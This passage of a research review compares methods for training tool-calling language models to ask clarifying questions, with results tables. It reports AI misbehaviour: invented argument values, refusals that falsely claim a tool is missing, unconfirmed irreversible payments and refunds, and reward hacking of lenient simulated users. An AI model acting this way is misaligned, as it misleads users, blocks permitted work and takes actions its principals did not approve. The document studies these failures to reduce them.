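| With examples | 752 (71%) | 284 (27%) | 1,143 (88%) | 132 (10%) |
| With preferences | 681 (64%) | 259 (24%) | 992 (77%) | 148 (11%) |

Preference training was only slightly better than training on examples at preventing invented values, and the model asked fewer questions. After preference training, it said it couldn't help in 107 cases where it should have asked, compared with 14 after training on examples. Its higher overall score came from requests that the tools could not fulfill, where it chose the right reply 850 times out of 1,295, up from 520.

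Preference training also made the model the most reluctant to call a tool when a request was complete, which seems to contradict its good result on BFCL. Differences in scoring may explain part of this. Ross and colleagues warn that the trained models came to favor the wording of their training replies, which can distort a comparison of ready-made replies, whereas BFCL grades what the model writes.

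In these counts, the examples multiplied the odds of asking by about 6.5 when a value was missing and by about 7.2 when none was. By this measure, the model became more likely to ask in general but no better at recognizing when it should. Prompts can have the same effect.

A general shift toward asking can still be worthwhile if the missing values matter enough. With NoisyToolBench's mix of roughly 84 requests that lack information and 850 complete ones, training on examples would prevent about 36 invented values and add about 74 unnecessary questions.

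Models that Ross and colleagues did not train varied widely in how often they made a call when a value was missing. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 95% of cases, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B in 39%, and xLAM 7B, from the family that APIGen's researchers trained, in 31%. However, xLAM 7B also asked a question in response to 30% of the complete requests.

### The comparison with GPT-4o

Ross and colleagues' preference-trained models beat GPT-4o when all were scored the same way. The 4B model got 64.3 and the 8B model 66.1, while GPT-4o, which had no When2Call training, got 61.3. For these scores, each model wrote its own replies and GPT-4 Turbo sorted them into the four kinds. Ross and colleagues conclude that the GPT-4 models outperform their own, although they scored the two groups differently for that comparison. They scored their own models by the probabilities the models gave to ready-made replies,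 which they could not obtain for GPT-4o.

The F1 scores for the 8B model and GPT-4o are also on different scales. The counts in the appendix reproduce the 8B model's 52.4 only as an average over four kinds of reply, including the direct answer, which always scores zero because it is never correct. GPT-4o's score can't include such a zero, since its F1 equals its accuracy. Averaged over the other three kinds of reply, the 8B model scores 69.9.

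None of this shows that the small models are clearly better. The judged test had only 300 requests, so a lead of three to five points could be due to chance. The small models had also trained on items that the same generator wrote from the same instructions as the test items.

### Whole conversations: AskToAct

When2Call covers the conversation only up to the model's question. In *ASKTOACT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on whole conversations, from the vague request to the finished calls. They began with requests whose correct calls were known, then had GPT-4 remove one or more values or replace them with something vaguer. A request for fried chicken might become a request for food. This produced 3,684 requests, of which 296 stayed complete.

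GPT-4 then wrote a question for each missing value, the user's answers came from templates, and each conversation ended with the correct calls. The researchers inserted a bad question, such as one the user had already answered, into 1,565 conversations and followed it with a correction. They left the bad question out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that the model would learn to correct such mistakes without learning to make them.

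They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, on tools for daily life. They tested it on other daily-life requests and on tools from two fields absent from its training, multimedia and Hugging Face's machine-learning models. The table shows the results with simulated users of varying personalities. The argument score measures whether the final calls contained the right values.

| Model | Missing values obtained, daily life | Missing values obtained, new fields | Argument score, daily life | Argument score, new fields |
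|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, before training | 69.1% | 57.9% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, after training | 79.5% | 66.9% | 73.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4% | 59.0% | 69.8 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 61.3% | 76.7 | 66.0 |

Before the training, LLaMA-2 already obtained most of the missing values, though it asked many unnecessary questions. Its main failing was that it could hardly turn the answers into tool calls, so the training improved that step the most.

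In the separate ablation, which used 100 requests, training on ordinary clarification conversations reduced the share of missing values the model failed to obtain only from 36.7% to 34.3%. Adding the conversations with corrected mistakes reduced it to 26.8%. Conversations without mistakes apparently teach a model little about noticing what it has overlooked. The added conversations also increased imprecise questions from 7.4% to 15.3% of turns.

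### What deleting a value leaves out

Researchers like to delete details from working requests because they then know the missing value, the right question and the correct final call in advance. ClarifyBench and NoisyToolBench also relied on altering working requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting gaps may not resemble the ones people leave. A program picks a parameter at random, whereas people tend to omit what seems obvious to them or what they think the assistant knows.

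Deletion also labels every missing argument as a reason to ask. When2Call restricts this to required parameters, but a required parameter can still be trivial. A schema that requires a temperature unit would produce training examples in which the model must ask for it, even if the answer hardly matters. The training data contain no information about L, the loss from a wrong guess, so they can't teach a model when guessing is acceptable.

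The simulated answers are also usually too tidy. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated users that send fragments such as "Book train, 2", break off mid-sentence, express impatience or ask for services that don't exist. Training small models only on cooperative conversations improved their performance much less with these users than with cooperative ones.

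Adding incomplete requests to a larger training set has had mixed results. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 5,000 long generated conversations, some of which include a request with a missing value and a question about it. Training on these conversations raised accuracy on BFCL conversations that withhold a required value from 7.0% to 30.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 11.0% to 24.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. It lowered accuracy from 19.0% to 16.5% for Granite 4.1 3B, although that model's accuracy on ordinary conversations rose by 11 points.

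The clarification examples probably account for little of these gains. In a smaller version of the experiment, Crouse and colleagues removed both these examples and examples of tool errors. Accuracy fell by 3 points when a value was missing and by 6 points in ordinary conversations, so the removed examples did not help specifically with asking.

### When guessing comes back

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, found that training can improve how a model handles missing values in one setting but make it fill in unsupported arguments in another. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a mix of public tool-calling data and tasks from a simulated office with 18 tools for managing contacts, calendars, email and to-do lists. Some of the office tasks required the model to ask what time a meeting should start.

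Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 22.5% on BFCL conversations that withhold a required value. It rose by a similar amount on ordinary conversations, from 26.0% to 35.5%, so the model may simply have become better at long exchanges.

On 240 requests for which no offered tool was suitable, the model did worse after the training, correctly making no call in 180 cases, down from 213. In the failures that Kovalenko and Redchych examined, it picked the tool closest in topic and filled in any arguments the request didn't provide. For example, when asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait, it called a tool for looking up genetic variants and entered "Lion" as the variant's identifier.

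The researchers mention Wang and colleagues' view that next-token training causes this failure, but their own results suggest that the fine-tuning data is responsible. The pre-trained model was the same before and after, but it had now been trained on public examples that all contained a call. When the researchers replaced 1,500 of those examples with requests that the model should decline because the offered tools were related but unsuitable, it correctly made no call in 215 cases. Fine-tuning data can therefore bring back or remove this kind of guessing, at least when the mistake is choosing an unsuitable tool.

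The fix was quite specific. In another version, the researchers added office tasks where the necessary tool was missing and the right reply was to say so. These tasks had no effect on the 240 requests, where a plausible tool was always present.

The model's ability to ask was equally specific. Learning to ask for a missing time had not taught it to ask which of two people to invite. In some test tasks, two contacts had the same first name and the model had to ask which one the user meant. Every version failed all of these tasks, as did the original model. One version, trained on the full mix of office and public data, invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting tasks, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

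Preference training didn't help here either. Some of the pairs ranked asking above acting on a guess, but the preference-trained model also scored zero on the tasks with two contacts. Its overall success rate on the harder office tests was 2.6 points lower than that of a model given the same amount of further training on examples alone. This conflicts with When2Call's more favorable result, perhaps because guessing was only one of 18 kinds of mistake in the pairs. Other pairs ranked refusals below calls, which pushed the model towards calling.

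### Models that learned to refuse

The first version of the office agent became far too cautious because about 780 of the public training examples contained stock refusals, such as a statement that the assistant had no access to a suitable tool. These refusals had little to do with asking for missing arguments. After training on these examples, the model made no call for 374 of 400 simple BFCL requests, and in 255 of those replies it said that it lacked the tool it had just received. Its accuracy on BFCL's standard calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%.

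The model succeeded on 99% of the tasks in the researchers' own office test, so that test did not reveal the problem. Removing the refusals and limiting other training examples without a tool call restored accuracy to 84.8%. However, the model started supplying unsupported arguments again because the removed examples had taught it when to decline.

Smaller or weaker models reacted more strongly. After training that included the tasks with the necessary tool missing, Falcon3-3B went from 6.2 calls per task to 0.01 on shopping tools it had not seen. It made no unsafe calls there, but it also did almost nothing else.

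### Whether the training carries over to new tools

A developer usually wants a model to ask for missing arguments even when the tool did not exist when the model was trained. When2Call provides some evidence that training can achieve this, because its training and test requests come from different collections. However, both collections went through the same process, so the test is better evidence of how a model handles new tools than of how it handles requests that omit information in new ways.

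In AskToAct, the trained model's habit of asking carried over fairly well to tools from new fields, but its ability to put the answers into unfamiliar calls carried over less well. The share of missing values it obtained fell by 12.6 points, about half of GPT-4o's drop of 24.2 points. Its argument score fell by 20.9 points, about twice as much as GPT-4o's, and ended below that of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such training.

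Kovalenko and Redchych used shopping tools to test a related habit, asking for confirmation before an irreversible action. Overall success on 547 tasks rose from 74% to 83%, although the model had never trained on these tools. But payments, cancellations and refunds made without confirmation rose from 7 to 24. With the 1,500 examples of declining unsuitable tools, that number reached 64, and overall success fell back to 74%. The examples that corrected one kind of guess had made the model more likely to act once it judged that a tool fit.

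One likely reason is that a model learns to ask before using particular tools, which it recognizes by name. Crouse and colleagues replaced function names with random strings during training to prevent this kind of overfitting. Kovalenko and Redchych renamed the office tools in a third of their office examples and stated in each tool's description whether its effects could be undone. Unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19, and the researchers found no statistically significant improvement in safety. They suggest renaming every tool in every example but have not yet tried this.

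## Rewarding the decision to wait: TRUST and other reinforcement learning

TRUST is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for waiting when information is missing. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a benchmark conversation in which a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. One agent picked Apple and added it. When the user later specified Zeta Corp, the agent added that too, but Apple stayed on the list. An agent trained with TRUST first asked which company the user meant, and called the tools only once it had the name.

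In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and learns from their scores. Scoring only finished tasks can make guessing worse, as the experiments with mathematics problems showed. TRUST and several related methods therefore also score the decision to ask or stop.

### How TRUST scores a decision

At each decision, the model can answer directly, call a tool, ask the user or say that it can't help. TRUST calculates the reward in five steps:

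1. The model writes several replies to the same request, four in the first experiment.
2. Software compares the action in each reply with the action labeled as right.
3. It calculates each reply's perplexity, a measure of how unsure the model was of its own words. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and 2 means that the model gave each token a probability of one half on average.
4. It subtracts the average perplexity of the right replies from that of the wrong ones. The difference, m, is positive if the model was surer of the right replies.
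5. It converts m into a weight, w, between 0 and 1, and uses w in the reward.

The formulas are:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the reply's tokens)

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/0.1))

reward = format + answer + w × action

The format term checks the layout of the reply, and the answer term checks its content against a reference. The action term is 3 for the right action and 1 for most wrong ones. It is 2 if the model asks instead of declining, calls a tool instead of answering directly, or does the reverse of either.

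Suppose two replies to "Set an alarm to wake me up" ask what time to set it for, and two call the tool with "07:00". If the questions have a perplexity of 1.1 and the calls 1.3, w is 0.88. Each question then gets 2.64 points for its action, and each call gets 0.88. If the perplexities are reversed, so that the model is surer of the calls, w is 0.12 and the points fall to 0.36 for each question and 0.12 for each call.

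Zhou and colleagues say that w pushes the model to be less sure of its wrong decisions, but it is not clear from the formula how. All replies in a group share the same w. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares replies only within their group, and its standard form divides the rewards by their spread, so w would cancel out if the action were the only term. In the full formula, w sets how much the action counts relative to the format and the answer. The action counts least when the model is surest of its mistakes, though one might expect training to work better if it counted most then.

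The action term also treats an invented time and an unnecessary question as equally bad, since each scores 1. It does not include L, the loss from a wrong guess, so a model learns to handle a payment and an alarm label the same way.

### What TRUST changed

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on When2Call's training data. They compared TRUST with a version of its reward that omits w, and with two methods that need no training, SAGE-Agent and AUQ. AUQ has the model state its confidence and reconsider when that confidence is low.

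| Method | When2Call accuracy | BFCL, value withheld | ToolSandbox, all tasks | ToolSandbox, insufficient information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% | 35.0% | 52.9 | 90.8 |
| AUQ | 56.4% | 16.0% | 55.5 | 84.9 |
| SAGE-Agent | 73.4% | 19.0% | 52.5 | 71.1 |
| Same reward without w | 72.5% | 25.0% | 39.4 | 96.0 |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 45.5% | 56.4 | 94.4 |

The BFCL column covers conversations like the one about the watchlist. TRUST did best there, but the model still failed more than half of them. Whatever the mechanism, w clearly helped. Without it, the model became too cautious. It had the best score when information was insufficient, but its overall ToolSandbox score fell by more than 13 points.

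TRUST did worse on some measures. When no tool was available, the model invented a call in 17.8% of cases, compared with 5.7% for the reward without w. Its accuracy on long BFCL conversations fell from 51.0% to 34.5%. The experiment also doesn't show whether TRUST beats a prompt like Ask-when-Needed, because neither AUQ nor SAGE-Agent is a plain instruction to ask for missing values.

The second experiment used whole conversations. A larger model picked out at most two decisive turns in each and labeled the right action and reply. The agent earned the decision reward at those turns, without the format term, on top of a checklist score for the whole conversation:

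reward = checklist score + sum of the decision rewards at the labeled turns

Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on examples, after which it scored 95.7 on ToolSandbox's scenarios with insufficient information. Reinforcement learning with the checklist alone lowered this score to 55.6, while TRUST lowered it only to 90.7. The overall score rose from 50.4 to 61.2 with the checklist alone and to 68.3 with TRUST.

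This is direct evidence that rewarding task completion can teach a tool-calling model to go ahead without the information it needs. It also suggests that labeling one or two turns per conversation prevents most of the damage. But the researchers had filtered the conversations to balance the four actions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

### Pausing and resuming: GRIL

The When2Call data in Zhou and colleagues' first experiment end when the model asks its question. GRIL, from *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also rewards what the model does with the answer it gets. It uses mathematics problems, half of them with a necessary fact removed.

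Untrained models often noticed the gap and carried on. They would write something like "we need to know", then "let us assume", and build a long solution on an invented number. GRIL gives a model up to four turns to do better:

1. If the model tries to solve an incomplete problem, the training environment tells it that it is wrong.
2. If the model writes "insufficient information", the environment supplies the missing fact.
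3. The model then solves the completed problem.

The reward for an incomplete problem is

0.3 × D × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × S

where D is the basic reward for pausing, n is the number of turns before the model paused, and S is the reward for a correct solution. For a complete problem, the model earns S for solving it and loses 2 points if it pauses unnecessarily.

The table shows how often each model noticed the missing fact and, after the slash, how often it solved the problem. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing, and the fine-tuning used the same data as GRIL.

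| Model | No warning | Prompt | Fine-tuning on examples | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% / 2% | 46% / 21% | 65% / 32% | 91% / 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% / 21% | 82% / 55% | 90% / 63% | 88% / 74% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24% / 16% | 79% / 45% | 82% / 48% | 85% / 52% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% / 41% | 89% / 67% | 93% / 64% | 97% / 73% |

The largest gain was in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which rarely detected a missing fact without a warning. For the other three models, the prompt alone produced most of the improvement in detection, and GRIL mainly helped them solve the problem afterwards. That matters for tool calls too, because GPT-4o often failed to use the answers it received in NoisyToolBench.

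After training, the models still rarely paused on complete problems. On an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, the reported precision and recall imply that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the complete ones, up from 2.2%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate fell from 2.5% to 1.7%.

Always pausing would be a poor strategy. If, for example, D and S are both 1, a model that pauses immediately on an incomplete problem and then solves it scores 1. If it guesses first and pauses after the correction, it scores 0.85. If it pauses on a complete problem, it scores −1 even if it then solves it. A model that can recover from either mistake should therefore pause first only if it is more than 93% sure that something is missing.

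Those incentives are the reverse of what a user needs from an alarm tool, where a wrong guess wastes an hour and a question takes half a minute. The environment also corrects a wrong guess immediately, whereas the alarm software returns a success message. A developer who applied GRIL to tools would have to penalize the first guess much more heavily.

Conversations in GRIL are also easier than those real agents have with users. The environment always detects whether something is missing and supplies exactly the right fact, without the model having to say what it needs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real users may refuse, be unsure or give only part of the information, so the gains may not fully carry over.

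The GRIL experiments included two kinds of difficult reply from the environment. When the replies mixed the missing fact with irrelevant chat, Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate rose from 12.8% to 47.2% after GRIL. When the replies were only phrases such as "I don't know", its rate rose from 62.5% to 86.7%, but Qwen2.5-3B's barely changed (89.1% to 89.5%).

### More choices than calling: reliability alignment

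*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives models two choices besides calling a tool, "Change Tools" and "Talk To User". Its method, Relign, ranks a correct call highest, then either of these choices, and last a call with an unsuitable tool or an invented value.

Relign is preference training rather than reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but it learns from the model's own attempts. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples, 3,000 of them with missing values and 3,000 with unsuitable tools. They then sampled the model's attempts at the same tasks, ten in each round. GPT-4o sorted the actions into correct calls, the two new choices and hallucinated calls, which yielded 14,000 to 19,000 preference pairs per model.

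GPT-4o counted a value as invented if it had no clear basis in the user's request, so a lucky guess counted against the model. A reward based on the outcome would have treated the same guess as a success.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of hallucinated calls fell from 50.8% to 23.4% after fine-tuning on the examples and to 14.6% after the full Relign method. Preference training without the examples lowered it only to 46.1%, perhaps because the model had rarely asked or changed tools, leaving few such attempts to mark as preferred. With StepTool, an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewards useful steps, the rate was 52.9%. Relign raised the share of tasks completed without relying on a hallucinated call from 65.3% to 77.2%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-4o.

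These rates combine invented values with unsuitable tools, repeated calls and bad formats. The benchmark also treats requests with missing values as unsolvable, so it rewards the model for stopping but doesn't test what it does once the user answers. GPT-4o both created the preference pairs and graded the results, so Relign may have learned some of GPT-4o's quirks. However, people agreed with its grading 92.7% of the time.

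Relign ranks a correct call above a question when the request is complete, so a model that can make the call has no reason to ask. Xu and colleagues found improvements on complete requests as well, so the model had evidently not started asking about everything.

### Rewarding the question itself

TRUST, GRIL and Relign mainly reward the choice to wait. They don't measure how useful a question is, so "Could you tell me more?" might receive the same reward as "What time should I set it for?" Other methods score a question by what the user's answer reveals.

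Li and colleagues, whose prompts made Qwen2.5-7B question clear and ambiguous requests alike, also trained that model with two extra rewards. The first measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes once the user has replied:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model calculates these probabilities. The second reward adds 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request. It deducts 0.3 points for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. The table shows results on questions about financial tables. Answer quality measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

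| Reward besides the answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Bonus for when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The bonus taught the model when to ask, and the information-gain reward improved its answers. But only 16% of the questions were ambiguous, so about 60% of the ones the model asked the user to clarify were already clear. The information-gain reward may encourage these unnecessary requests, because the model can gain up to 0.6 points from a revealing reply and loses only 0.3 for asking when it didn't need to. This comparison is rough because the researchers scale the two rewards separately.

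Trinh and colleagues used their benchmark, HiL-Bench, to train Qwen3 32B. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a hidden gap and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. If a task has four gaps, finding one adds 0.25 to this final reward. A question is then worth asking if its chance of success is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%, so a model could ask five useless questions for every useful one and still gain reward overall.

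Training raised the shares of relevant questions, gaps found and tasks solved. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. But the tests had only 30 tasks in each field. Every task also contained gaps, so the tests could not show whether the model learned to act on complete requests without asking questions.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to decide, after each tool result, whether an agent should ask the user a question. The reward for a question is how much it raises the probability of the user's true goal, and the reward for not asking is 0. Averaged over five agents, success on customer service tasks rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. Success peaked at a moderate number of questions.

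Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that a language model judged to be good. With that reward, success on airline tasks fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, whereas rewarding information gain raised it to 17.3%. *SpeakRL* (2025) also uses a language model to judge questions, but reports better task success and shorter conversations. A judge's opinion may work as a reward in some settings, though a question can be well worded without being useful.

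| Method | What earns the reward | What an unnecessary question costs | Size of models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | Choosing the right one of four actions | Earns 1 instead of 3, before weighting | 4–8B |
| GRIL | Pausing early, then solving the problem | 2 points | 0.6–3B |
| Relign | A correct call first, then asking or changing tools | Ranks below a correct call | 7–8B |
| Li and colleagues | Asking about ambiguous requests and getting a useful reply | 0.3 points | 3–9B |
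| Trinh and colleagues | Asking about hidden gaps | 0.1 points | 32B |
| Deng and colleagues | A reply that makes the user's goal more probable | No fixed penalty, but a distracting reply lowers the reward | 1.5–4B |

None of these rewards depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A developer could multiply the penalty for an invented value by an estimate of L for each tool, so that the model learns to ask about payments more readily than about alarm sounds.

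### Simulated users in training

Reinforcement learning needs far more replies than people could reasonably write, so a program or another language model usually plays the user. This gives the model another way to earn the reward without learning to ask well. Deng and colleagues found that if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to a generic question, the model learns to exploit this. Their stricter simulated user gives information only in reply to a specific, relevant question.

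Task scores may not reveal such a problem. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that a simulated user can leak information, make up facts or end the conversation early without changing the task reward. An agent trained with a simulator that leaks information might score well without learning what to ask a real person.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this kind of training with 283 people. They trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, then had people compare the results on writing tasks. Training with the usual kind of simulator, a language model told to act as a user, raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in simulated conversations. But people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance.

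When the simulator had instead learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve results on an automatic test, but using a larger simulator trained on real messages did. The choice of simulator made no significant difference for mathematics and coding, where answers are more clearly right or wrong. Tool calls resemble those tasks once every value is known, but finding out what a user wants is closer to the open-ended conversations where the simulator mattered most.

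Simulated users also distort tests of agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones, and that changing the simulator changed agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points.

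Training with simulated users can still work. UserRL is a training framework that covers both clarifying questions and tool calls. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that tests with real people confirmed UserRL's gains. It also reports that real users are often vague rather than cooperative.

Zhou et al., Qiu et al. and Xu et al. report no tests of TRUST, GRIL or Relign with real users, and no results for these methods on models larger than 8B. After TRUST training, the 4B model scored 80.8% on When2Call, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4's 80.5%, but only the 4B model had been trained on that benchmark's data.

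When Trinh and colleagues tested frontier models on database tasks in April 2026, GPT-5.4 asked about 23% of the hidden gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. The researchers trained only the 32B model, so their experiment doesn't show how much the same reward would help a frontier model.
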